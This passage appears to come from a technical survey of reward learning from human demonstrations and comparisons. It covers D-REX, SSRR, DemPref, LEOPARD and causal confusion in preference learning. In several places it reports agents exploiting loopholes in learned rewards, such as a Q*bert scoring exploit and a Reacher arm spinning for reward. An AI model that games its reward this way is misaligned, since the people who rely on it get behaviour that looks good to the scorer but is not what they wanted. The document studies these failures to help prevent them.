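Some of D-REX's wins are weaker evidence that it learned something about the goal. The Q\*bert agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, the constant reward of 1 per time step also beat the best of these demonstrations, although D-REX scored higher still. The evidence is stronger in Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, where the constant reward fell short of the demonstrator, though only narrowly in Seaquest.

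In Pong, the clone won on average, but the agent D-REX produced from it lost, by 21 points in its worst game. An agent trained on the constant reward did better, scoring about −5. T-REX's Pong reward had favoured long games without a clear winner. D-REX may have learned a similar reward, since a noisy player loses points quickly and a better one keeps the rally going.

### How much worse each noise level is

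D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that this discards useful information. Take three runs with increasing noise and returns r₁, r₂ and r₃. If r₁ and r₃ are fixed, the part of the ranking loss that depends on r₂ is

log(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)) + log(1 + exp(r₃ − r₂))

Raising r₂ increases the first term and reduces the second. The two effects balance when the gaps are equal, so the best value is r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2. Runs with 0%, 50% and 100% noise therefore get the same middle return as runs with 0%, 1% and 100% noise, even though 1% noise should barely matter.

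The objection is right about the loss but overstates the effect on D-REX. The reward network scores states, and a run with 1% noise passes through nearly the same states as one with none, so the network can hardly give them very different returns. In the MuJoCo experiments, Brown, Goo and Niekum also discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, so the 0% and 1% runs would never have been compared. The loss is still biased towards equally spaced returns, which for evenly spaced noise levels means a bias towards rewards under which performance falls roughly linearly as noise increases. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* gives a separate example in which minimising the ranking loss on correct comparisons produces a badly wrong reward.

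To find out how performance really falls, Chen and colleagues trained agents on five Atari games and five MuJoCo tasks with three reinforcement learning algorithms, then added noise. A curve with four parameters fitted the results well:

σ(ε) = c / (1 + exp(−k(ε − x₀))) + y₀

Here c sets the height of the drop, x₀ its position, k its steepness and y₀ the curve's vertical offset. With c = 1,000, k = −10, x₀ = 0.3 and y₀ = 0, the return is 953 without noise, 948 at 1% noise, 119 at 50% and 1 at 100%. Averaging the returns at 0% and 100% noise would give 477 for both 1% and 50%.

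The curve explained 99.6% of the variation in performance on average, compared with 81.2% under D-REX's assumption. The close fit is less impressive for the Atari games than for the robots, because Chen and colleagues used only five noise levels for the games, and a curve with four parameters can fit almost any five points that fall smoothly.

Their own method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), estimates this curve without the true reward. It begins with adversarial IRL (AIRL), which resembles GAIL but structures its classifier so that a reward function can be extracted from it. SSRR adds noise to the AIRL policy, scores each noisy run with the AIRL reward and fits the four-parameter curve to those scores. It then trains a new reward network by regression to predict each run's return as the curve's value at that run's noise level. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning to optimise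 a policy for the new reward.

AIRL's reward is unreliable for very noisy runs because its classifier trains mostly on runs by the current policy. Chen and colleagues therefore added noise during AIRL's training as well, and called this version Noisy-AIRL.

They compared SSRR with D-REX on three simulated robots by measuring the correlation between learned and true returns, where 1 is perfect. The result depends heavily on which policy produced the noisy runs:

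| Robot | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL runs | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL runs | D-REX, AIRL runs | SSRR, cloned runs | D-REX, cloned runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Hopper | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.80 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Ant | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The last column gives the correlations for D-REX as Brown, Goo and Niekum designed it, with cloned runs. In their introduction, however, Chen and colleagues report correlations of 0.854, 0.797 and 0.621 for D-REX. The Hopper figure there comes from AIRL runs, which makes D-REX look better, and 0.854 looks like a typo for 0.845. They also report that D-REX put 80% of Hopper runs in the right order. That doesn't fit a correlation near zero, so the 80% figure probably doesn't come from cloned runs either.

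In the full table, both methods fail on Hopper with cloned runs and do well with Noisy-AIRL runs, so nearly all of the gain there comes from better runs rather than the regression. On Ant, SSRR needs both the better runs and the regression, because it is barely better than D-REX with cloned runs, and D-REX gets worse with Noisy-AIRL runs.

Hopper's near-zero correlation is surprising, because D-REX had nearly doubled the best demonstration's score there. A change to the task may explain it. An attempt at Hopper normally ends when the robot falls, and Chen and colleagues point out that any constant positive reward then correlates almost perfectly with the true one, because longer attempts score higher. They turned off this early ending for Hopper and Ant. Much of D-REX's original Hopper result may therefore have come from surviving longer, as it did in several of the Atari games.

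Policies trained on SSRR's rewards scored 2,853 on HalfCheetah, 3,298 on Hopper and 3,944 on Ant, or 263%, 292% and 341% of the average demonstration's score. D-REX's policies scored 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185. Chen and colleagues, who criticize D-REX, ran the experiment and found that both methods beat the best demonstration on all three robots. For each method, they trained policies on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward, which requires knowing the true reward.

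Chen and colleagues also tested SSRR on a physical robot arm that learned a table tennis topspin stroke. They guided the arm by hand through five strokes that cleared the net narrowly, with little speed or spin. SSRR's successful strokes returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations (162 pixels per second against 123). They claim 40% more topspin in their abstract, but they measured spin by the ball's downward acceleration, which includes gravity and was only 14% higher (364 against 319). The comparison covers ten successful strokes and excludes failures. SSRR's policy succeeded 75% of the time, against 20% for AIRL. The samples are small, but they show that the approach can learn from human demonstrations outside a simulator.

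### Long games against an opponent

Walking robots repeat the same motion, so a short snippet shows most of what matters. In a long game, one snippet may show an attack and another a defence, and ranking them makes little sense. A player can also lose progress to an opponent. This is a problem because D-REX's Atari snippets follow T-REX's rule that the snippet from the better run starts no earlier than the one from the worse run, which favours rewards that only rise.

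In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) adapted D-REX to such games. They tested their method, SPLASH, on capture-the-flag between teams of two simulated boats. A person pressed keys to choose tactics such as "attack", "guard" and "retreat", and ready-made controllers steered the boats to carry them out. After 50 human games, a clone that chose among these tactics won 99 of 100 games against a standard computer opponent. A clone trained on the low-level steering from the same games won two. This difference matters because D-REX depends on a clone that plays better than chance.

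SPLASH adds noise by choosing random tactics, and it compares whole games, sampled at intervals, instead of snippets. It also requires the reward to be higher at the end of a won game than at the start, and lower at the end of a lost one. A smoothness penalty discourages sudden jumps in reward between neighbouring moments. SPLASH drops any pair in which the noisier game had the better score or result.

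Crowley and colleagues trained the reward on games with at least 50% noise, excluding those won by more than two captures, and tested it on better games. SPLASH's predicted returns followed the true score more closely than D-REX's. SPLASH's reward also rose when the team captured a flag and fell when the opponents captured one, while D-REX's was too erratic to show either change clearly.

However, the comparison favours SPLASH, because SPLASH uses the score and the result of each game and D-REX doesn't. The reward network's input also includes both teams' captures, so a reward that follows the score is less of an achievement than it would be if the score were hidden, as it was in Brown, Goo and Niekum's Atari games.

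Crowley and colleagues also didn't train a policy on the learned reward. Their boats won one game, lost one and drew one on the Charles River in Boston, but those boats ran the clone. The games show that the cloned tactics work on real water, but no one has yet tested whether SPLASH's reward would produce a better player than the demonstrator.

Crowley and colleagues chose not to build on SSRR. They argue that its adversarial step takes a lot of computation and tends to do badly on complex tasks, and that assuming the shape of the noise curve may bias the result.

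### Errors the demonstrator always makes

Adding noise shows what happens when someone behaves less like the demonstrator, but it cannot show whether the demonstrator was right to begin with. This problem does not appear in Brown, Goo and Niekum's calculation because they assume the clone has the same chance of choosing a right action in every state, whereas people are often reliable in some situations and consistently wrong in others.

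Suppose a driver passes ten junctions, each with two roads, and earns a reward of 1 for each better road taken. The driver chooses well at eight junctions. At the other two, the roads are a tunnel and a bridge. The tunnel is better, but the driver always takes the bridge.

| Noise level | Good turns at the eight junctions | Tunnels taken | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
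| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Both of D-REX's assumptions hold. The clone earns more than a random driver, and more noise lowers its expected return. But more noise also makes tunnels more common, so a reward with separate weights for good turns and tunnels gets a negative weight on tunnels.

The result can be derived exactly. Noise is equally likely to disturb each choice, so the best prediction of which of two trips was less noisy depends only on how many choices in each match the clone's. A good turn is a match and a tunnel is a mismatch, so the best-fitting reward adds some amount for each good turn and subtracts the same amount for each tunnel. A policy that maximises this reward makes eight good turns, takes the bridge twice and earns 8, as the driver does.

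D-REX can still correct the driver if the reward uses a feature that all ten junctions share. If the only feature is the number of faster roads taken, counting the tunnels, the total falls from 8 to 6.5 to 5 as noise increases, because the driver takes the faster road at eight of the ten junctions when there is no noise. The weight is then positive, so the learner takes the faster road everywhere, including both tunnels, and earns 10. This may be how D-REX improved on a slow HalfCheetah, where one feature, forward speed, matters at every step.

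Errors that the driver makes only sometimes are also easier to correct. Suppose again that tunnels have their own weight, and that the clone takes them as often as the driver does:

| How often the driver takes the tunnel | Tunnels at ε = 0 | At ε = 0.5 | At ε = 1 | Learned weight on tunnels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Negative |
| Half the time | 1 | 1 | 1 | About zero |
| Three times in four | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1 | Positive |

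A driver who takes the tunnel three times in four makes mistakes, but D-REX learns to take it every time and so outperforms the driver. As in the earlier calculation, this requires the driver to be right more often than chance, but here that must hold for each feature separately, not just on average.

SSRR has the same limit, because its regression gives every run at a given noise level the same target, even when the noise happened to correct a mistake. SPLASH can avoid the problem by dropping pairs in which the noisier trip scored higher, but someone has to supply the score.

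Human demonstrations are likely to contain errors of this kind. Chen and colleagues cite a 1995 analysis that lists unnecessary actions and mistaken intentions among five sources of poor demonstrations. Either can be habitual. *Imitating the Imperfect* calls non-random errors "structured" and treats handling them as a separate requirement for an imitation method.

A driver who takes the bridge out of habit could supply the missing information by comparing a trip through the tunnel with the same trip over the bridge. D-REX would have to give that answer more weight than the many pairs generated by adding noise, which favor the bridge. A driver who mistakenly believes the bridge is faster would get the comparison wrong too.

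## What is gained by combining demonstrations with comparisons?

A learner that has both demonstrations and comparisons from a person needs a way to weigh one against the other. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) puts them in the same form by treating each as a choice from a set of options. The options differ between demonstrations and comparisons, but the paper matches every option to a trajectory whose return the learner can calculate. The Boltzmann model then gives the probability that the person picks each option.

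| Signal | Options | Matching trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have produced | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's planned path, bent to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | Switching the robot off or leaving it on | Stopping on the spot, or carrying on |

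For a correction, the learner looks for the smooth path closest to the original one that keeps the same start and end.

Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug, where the reward has weights for walking on the rug, dirtying it and reaching a goal. If two paths both reach the goal and only one crosses the rug, comparing them gives no information about the weight for reaching the goal. A correction doesn't either, since every corrected path still ends at the goal. A demonstration does, because the person could have stopped elsewhere.

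With demonstrations and corrections, the learner has to guess which options the person considered, and it may guess wrong. In the earlier example of three routes, a perfect chooser who takes B over A and C must value scenic stretches at most half as much as fast ones. But if the driver has never heard of route A, taking B shows only that B is better than C, which is true under the driver's real weights. Comparisons avoid this problem because the person sees both options on the screen.

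To combine signals, the learner multiplies their probabilities, each with its own β, and applies Bayes' rule. This assumes that the signals are independent once the reward is known. The assumption fails if a driver wrongly believes that a bridge is faster than a tunnel, because that belief affects both the driver's trips and the driver's comparisons, and the learner counts it as two pieces of evidence.

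### A rough prior from demonstrations

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, had already combined the two signals in a method called DemPref. It assumes a linear reward and starts by treating all weight vectors of length at most 1 as equally likely. For a demonstration with feature totals f, it then multiplies the probability of each weight vector w by exp(βw · f). This shortcut omits the Boltzmann denominator, which also depends on w, so it favours weights that give the demonstration a high return even if those weights give other trajectories a higher one. The robot then refines this rough prior by asking the person to compare trajectories.

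In simulations by Palan and colleagues, a robot learned as accurately from one demonstration and ten questions as it did from questions alone when asking 30 in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 in a reaching task for a robot arm. One demonstration therefore saved 10 to 25 questions, though two of the totals exceed the 25 questions per run that the paper describes and may be extrapolations. Three demonstrations were worse than one in the reaching task, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of demonstrating it well. Poor demonstrations can concentrate the prior on the wrong weights.

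They also tested DemPref with 15 people and a physical robot arm, which had to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying close to the table. Each person trained the robot both with Bayesian IRL, from five demonstrations, and with DemPref, from one demonstration and 15 questions. Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better, and they preferred DemPref for future use (p = 0.02 for both).

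Palan and colleagues chose the numbers of demonstrations and comparison questions so that the two methods would do about equally well with a simulated person. The difference therefore probably comes from how real people demonstrate. Many struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard. In several cases IRL put so much weight on avoiding the block that, when the block stood closer to the robot in the test, the arm didn't try to reach the goal. However, the study had no group that used only comparison questions, so it shows the value of adding questions to a demonstration but not of adding a demonstration to questions.

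Participants did not find DemPref easier to use (p = 0.30). The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or more than 11 minutes for all 15, and one participant found it hard to tell what the questions were about.

### Choosing questions that people can answer

A comparison has two possible answers, so it provides at most one bit of information, enough to halve a list of equally likely rewards. Picking a favourite from five trajectories provides at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, and ranking three provides at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6. In Palan and colleagues' simulations, ranking three trajectories worked as well as picking a favourite from five, as these similar limits would suggest.

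Most comparisons provide far less than their maximum. DemPref originally chose questions by "volume removal", which favours questions whose answer the robot cannot predict. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, proved that showing the person the same trajectory twice is a perfect question by this standard, because either answer is equally likely. They replaced it with information gain:

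information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the reward

The second term measures how hard the question is for the person. If the person would hesitate whatever their reward, the two terms cancel.

For example, suppose the robot assigns equal probability to two possible sets of weights for the driver, (1, 0.8, 0) and (1, 0.2, 0). The table shows three questions it could ask about routes A = (2, 2, 1), B = (3, 0, 0) and C = (0, 3, 0).

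| Question | Chance of the first answer, β = 1 | Volume removal score, β = 1 | Information gain, β = 1 | Information gain, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or A? | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| A or B? | 50% | 0.50 | 0.06 bits | 0.98 bits |
| B or C? | 78% | 0.34 | 0.08 bits | 0.001 bits |

At β = 1, volume removal scores the useless question as highly as "A or B?". Information gain gives "B or C?" a slightly higher score than "A or B?", because a driver with the second set of weights would answer it reliably. At β = 10, the driver would almost always choose B over C under either set of weights, so "A or B?" becomes by far the better question. The robot can therefore waste questions if its estimate of how reliably people answer is wrong.

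Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people with the physical arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each question. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they also saw the behaviour that each rule had taught, and they preferred the behaviour taught by information gain (p < 0.05).

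The robot can also subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, such as one for the person's time, and stop asking when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. The penalty must be in the same units as the information gain, so someone must decide how many seconds of a person's attention a bit is worth.

Bıyık and colleagues also argue that demonstrations should come first. A demonstration is equally informative whenever the person gives it, but the robot can choose better questions once it has seen one. Their proof covers a single question. It extends to a series only if picking the best next question each time yields at least as much information in total as any other series, and they acknowledge that choosing by information gain doesn't guarantee this. Still, when Jeon and colleagues let a simulated learner pick the type of feedback, demonstrations were the best choice early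 on and comparisons were best later.

### From Atari to LEOPARD

DemPref needs a short list of known features. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined demonstrations and comparisons without such a list. They first trained an agent to imitate human players, then improved it using rewards from a neural network trained on both comparisons and demonstrations. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

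The agent and its reward network learned together, and people kept comparing the agent's latest behaviour. When Ibarz and colleagues instead froze reward networks from successful runs and trained new agents on them, the agents did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because they found loopholes in the frozen rewards. During joint training, new comparisons had closed such loopholes as the agents discovered them. T-REX fixes its reward before training a policy, so it gets no new comparisons to correct the loopholes its agent finds.

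Training on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards became the standard approach, but the second stage can erase what the network learned from the demonstrations. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which uses both kinds of feedback throughout training. It turns all the feedback into partial orderings, which rank some pairs of trajectories and leave others unranked. It ranks good demonstrations above everything the learner has done, and examples of failure below it. A person can also rank the demonstrations against each other, and each comparison adds another ordering.

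For each trajectory i with something ranked below it, the reward network should make i the likely choice from a set that contains i and everything below it:

P(i) = exp(βRᵢ) / (exp(βRᵢ) + Σ exp(βRₖ)), summing over every k ranked below i

Suppose β = 1 and the network predicts a return of 3 for a good demonstration, 1 and 0 for two of the learner's attempts, and −1 for a failure. The demonstration has probability 0.83 against the other three. Each attempt is compared only with the failure, with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.73. The loss is the sum of the three values of −log P, or 0.63. Brown, Ek and Mullins proved that a loss below log 2 ≈ 0.69 means the network puts every ranked pair in the right order, as it does here.

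LEOPARD then trains the learner on this reward, adds the learner's new attempts to the orderings and repeats. Since demonstrations always rank above the learner's attempts, an attempt that surpasses a demonstration is still ranked below it, which works against extrapolation. The experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem because the demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward.

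The table gives the average final scores from 16 runs with simulated feedback. DeepIRL is a version of maximum entropy IRL with a neural network. Adversarial imitation learning with preferences (AILP) adds comparisons to a method similar to GAIL. For DeepIRL and AILP, the table shows the scores from the best of several training settings for each task.

| Method and feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
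|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| LEOPARD, demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| LEOPARD, both | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| LEOPARD, demonstrations and failures | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| LEOPARD, all three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |
| AILP, both | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |
| DeepIRL, demonstrations | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |
| DeepIRL, then comparisons | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |

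Given both kinds of feedback, LEOPARD beat the other two methods in all four tasks. Part of its advantage came from also using a correct ranking of the demonstrations, which the other methods cannot use.

All versions had the same total budget, so "both" means half as many demonstrations and half as many comparisons. Within LEOPARD, this mixture did better than demonstrations alone in two tasks and worse in two, though the differences are mostly small compared with the variation between runs. For DeepIRL, replacing half of the demonstrations with a second stage of training on comparisons lowered the score in every task, which suggests that the usual two-stage training was losing information.

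Failures helped only in Cliff Walking, where a wrong step carries a large penalty. In that task, demonstrations and failures without comparisons did better than the full mixture, although Brown, Ek and Mullins, who report these results, write that the full mixture did best. They also excluded Cliff Walking runs with extreme losses, up to three of the 16 for a version of LEOPARD and seven for one DeepIRL setting.

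### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments (six MuJoCo robots, a robot arm and three driving tasks). The six kinds were comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, ratings from 1 to 10, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A "description" here gives the average true reward of a cluster of similar states and actions, rather than a verbal account of it. For each kind of feedback, they generated 10,000 items, trained a reward network on them and then trained a policy on the learned reward.

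Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally did best, although demonstrations did better in Swimmer. That isn't very surprising, because 10,000 descriptions come close to a table of the true reward, and a person would find them hard to supply. The more useful result is that ordinary comparisons had no general advantage, and other kinds of feedback did as well or better in many environments.

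Metz and colleagues then added noise to the feedback. Rewards learned from ratings and comparisons became noticeably less accurate, while those learned from descriptions lost less accuracy. Moderate noise sometimes improved the policies, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the noise kept the network from giving too much weight to tiny differences between similar trajectories.

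Accurate rewards did not reliably produce good policies. In Humanoid, some policies performed almost as well as an expert even though their learned rewards correlated poorly with the true reward. In Ant, the correlation was high but the policies were poor. The correlations between learned and true returns in the tests of SSRR and D-REX are therefore harder to interpret, since a higher correlation need not mean a better policy.

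To combine the feedback, Metz and colleagues averaged the predictions of the six reward networks. In HalfCheetah the average did as well as the best single kind of feedback. In Walker2d it did no better than the typical kind, and giving more weight to the more confident networks didn't fix this. But averaging finished reward networks is a crude way to combine evidence, because it dilutes anything that only one network has learned. A single reward fitted to all the feedback must account for it.

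### Unlimited comparisons and limited patience

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that unlimited comparisons leave less reward ambiguity than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. A perfect demonstration shows that one trajectory is at least as good as every other from the same starting point. Comparing that trajectory with each of the others would give the same information. Comparisons can also rank two poor trajectories, or two that start in different places, which demonstrations and corrections cannot do.

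The proof assumes a linear reward, error-free answers and a person who will compare any two possible trajectories. It also assumes that at least one comparison adds information that the demonstrations don't already imply. Under these assumptions the result is nearly true by definition, much like the earlier result that a total ranking of policies is at least as informative as the optimal policy.

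With limited feedback, the order reverses. Larian and colleagues drew between 1 and 20 random pieces of each kind of feedback in a small grid world and measured the volume of reward weights that still fitted. Demonstrations left the least ambiguity at every sample size, and a single demonstration removed most of it. Comparisons came close only at 15 to 20. The paper's appendix describes comparisons as overtaking demonstrations, but that did not happen within this range. The test favoured demonstrations because the demonstrator never made a mistake and the learner did not choose which comparisons to ask for.

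How much can be learned from comparisons depends heavily on how they are chosen. In a second set of grid worlds, where the main danger was lava, random comparisons were less informative than emergency stops. Few random pairs of trajectories differed in whether they touched lava, while people stopped the robot just before it touched lava. When Larian and colleagues' algorithm chose both the environments and the questions, the rewards learned from comparisons led to almost no loss in new environments.

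They also proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can fail to determine the reward, as in the earlier example where only a fourth route could distinguish two sets of weights.

If a person can demonstrate a task reasonably well, an hour of their time is better spent on one or a few demonstrations followed by well-chosen comparisons than on either alone. Unless the person explains their answer, a comparison gives at most one bit of information, and in practice less. But watching two trajectories takes little skill, whereas participants in the robot arm study had to practise steering the arm before they could demonstrate anything.

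### A separate β for each signal

With one kind of feedback, we can set β to 1 by convention, but with two kinds, this fixes only one of the two coefficients. Both kinds of feedback depend on the same reward, so the ratio of the coefficients is a fact about the person, and it determines how much each kind counts.

Suppose the driver takes B by mistake, and the learner is again deciding between weights of (1, 0.8, 0), which are correct, and (1, 0.2, 0). The driver later says that A is better than B. If β = 1 for comparisons, each answer like this multiplies the odds in favour of the correct weights by 1.8. Two answers are more than enough to undo the mistake if β is also 1 for trips, but it takes ten answers if the learner assumes β = 10 for trips.

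*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested this in simulations and with people. It found that overestimating β can badly damage the learned reward, and that fitting β to data for each type of feedback works better than using a default value. Fitting helped even when people had systematic biases that the Boltzmann model doesn't describe. A low β stops the learner from treating biased choices as strong evidence, though it can't correct the bias.

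They also found that comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations when people act very suboptimally, even if β is the same for both. A likely reason is that an almost random demonstration is usually a mediocre trajectory, which many rewards fit about equally well. A comparison can use two very different trajectories, so even an unreliable answer gives some information about the reward. This reverses the ranking that Larian and colleagues found for perfect demonstrators, so the best mixture of demonstrations and comparisons depends on how well the person performs the task.

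### Training language models on both

Developers of language models use the same two signals in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train the model to copy demonstrations, which are answers written by people. They then fit a reward to people's comparisons of the model's answers, without using the demonstrations, and train the model to score well on that reward.

*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) argues that this wastes information, since a written answer is also evidence of what people prefer. In the terms of reward-rational choice, the writer picked it from all the answers they could have written. The paper's algorithm estimates the reward from both datasets and learns it jointly with the policy instead of in separate stages. The algorithm has a performance guarantee after a finite amount of training. In experiments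 with language models and simulated robots, it outperformed existing methods by large margins.

Whether adding demonstrations to comparisons helps depends on the kind of errors the demonstrations contain. Suppose comparisons and demonstrations give independent estimates of one reward weight, with typical errors of 1 and 2 respectively. If neither is biased, the best weighted average has a typical error of about 0.9, which is better than either alone. But if the demonstrations are also biased by more than about 2.2, perhaps because the demonstrators share a bad habit, the same average is worse than using the comparisons alone.

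## Why do comparisons teach the wrong feature, and does asking for reasons help?

Comparisons can mislead a learner even when every answer is correct. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every comparison, the robot picks up a large red box in one attempt and a small blue box in the other, and the person prefers the first. A reward for redness explains these answers as well as a reward for size. If the robot must later choose between a large blue box and a small red one, it may take the red one. Researchers call it causal confusion when the learned reward depends on a feature that merely accompanies the behaviour people prefer.

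Suppose the reward is linear and the two boxes always differ by one unit of size and one unit of redness. The Bradley–Terry probabilities then depend only on the sum of the two weights. Weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) for size and redness all give the larger, redder box a 0.88 probability of being chosen, so, as with the petrol stations, more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't separate them. If a large blue box is compared with a small red one instead, the difference in return is the size weight minus the redness weight. The first reward then favours the large box, the second favours neither, and the third favours the small box. This comparison would help a lot in distinguishing the rewards, but someone has to think of showing that pair.

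### Accurate rewards and poor behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of the problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three simulated tasks: in Reacher, an arm with two joints moves its fingertip to a target; in Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth; and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. They generated trajectories by adding random actions to a well-trained policy, much as D-REX does, but labelled every pair using the true reward, which gave 52,326 error-free comparisons per task. They then fitted a neural network to the comparisons and trained a policy on the learned reward.

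Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for the policy trained on the learned reward, then for the one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 45 / 3 | −43 / −6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 277 / 124 | −27 / 129 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 93% | 17 / 10 | −47 / 248 | 1% / 97% |

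The learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score in all three tasks, so the poor performance came from the reward, not from a failure of reinforcement learning to optimize it.

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun. In the training data, high joint speed was slightly correlated with high reward, so the network gave joint speed a small positive weight. This did little harm at ordinary speeds, but the policy reached speeds far outside the training data, where even a small weight produced a large reward. In Feeding, nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon backwards usually brought it closer. The network learned to reward moving backwards, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

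Removing irrelevant features, such as joint speeds, improved results on Reacher almost in proportion to the number removed. It didn't help in Feeding, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth matters and the network had learned the wrong function of that position.

Accuracy on new comparisons cannot reveal these errors if the new comparisons contain the same coincidences. When Tien and colleagues simulated a person who answers according to the Boltzmann model with β = 1, only about 3% of the labels were wrong. The rewards learned from these labels were at least as accurate on test comparisons as those learned from perfect labels, but they produced much worse policies. Adding more comparisons with the same error rate seemed to make the policies even worse.

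When the reward network in Feeding received no information about the food, the resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with 97% when the network received that information. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without any information about the food. A robot's sensors can therefore be good enough for doing a task but not for learning how people prefer it done.

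Two obvious remedies failed. A penalty for straying from the training data made performance worse, because the policy found ways to exploit the penalty too. Collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour over 50 rounds didn't fix the problem either. This is surprising, since new comparisons had closed loopholes in the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues. However, Tien and colleagues describe their test of new comparisons as preliminary.

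HalfCheetah was an exception. With the largest dataset, the learned reward was higher for the better policy, probably because the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed.

### Choosing comparisons that separate the features

Choosing comparisons carefully can help if the recordings contain the right pairs. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds with misleading features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents usually walk to the goal and stop there, still water looks like the aim.

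The IMPEC method sorts recordings into a single ranking. It picks the recording whose position would reveal most about the reward, finds that position with a few comparisons, and then infers how the recording compares with all the others in the ranking. With the same number of questions, IMPEC had the highest average return in five of the six tasks. In a task with lava, it scored 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary comparison learning. The evidence is modest, as each result comes from five runs and the p-values are as high as 0.1. Sorting also makes mistakes more harmful, because one wrong answer can misplace a recording and so produce many wrong comparisons.

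IMPEC depends on having some recordings in which the features don't occur together, such as one where an agent stops away from the goal. If the large box is red in every recording, no choice of pairs will show whether size or colour matters.

### Adding a reason to each comparison

Another option is to ask why the person prefers one attempt. Hwang and colleagues developed ReCouPLe, which learns from comparisons that come with short reasons, such as "the cube is larger". It works as follows:

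1. A language model, which stays fixed throughout training, turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ.
2. A trainable encoder turns each trajectory into a vector φ. The trajectory's return is φ · θ.
3. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part along the reason and a part orthogonal (at right angles) to it:

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

4. The return splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥ · θ and r⊥ = φ⊥ · θ. Training requires r∥ to explain the person's choice under the Bradley–Terry model, and discourages r⊥ from explaining it.

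For example, suppose ψ = (1, 1) and θ = (1, 0), and the encoder maps the preferred trajectory A to (3, 1) and the other trajectory B to (1, 1).

| Trajectory | φ | φ∥ | φ⊥ | r∥ | r⊥ | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary Bradley–Terry model uses the full difference of 2 and gives the person's choice a probability of 0.88. ReCouPLe counts only the part of the difference that lies along the reason, which is 1, so it gives the choice a probability of 0.73. It penalises the remaining 1. If training moves A to (3, 3), the returns are still 3 and 1, but the whole difference now lies along the reason.

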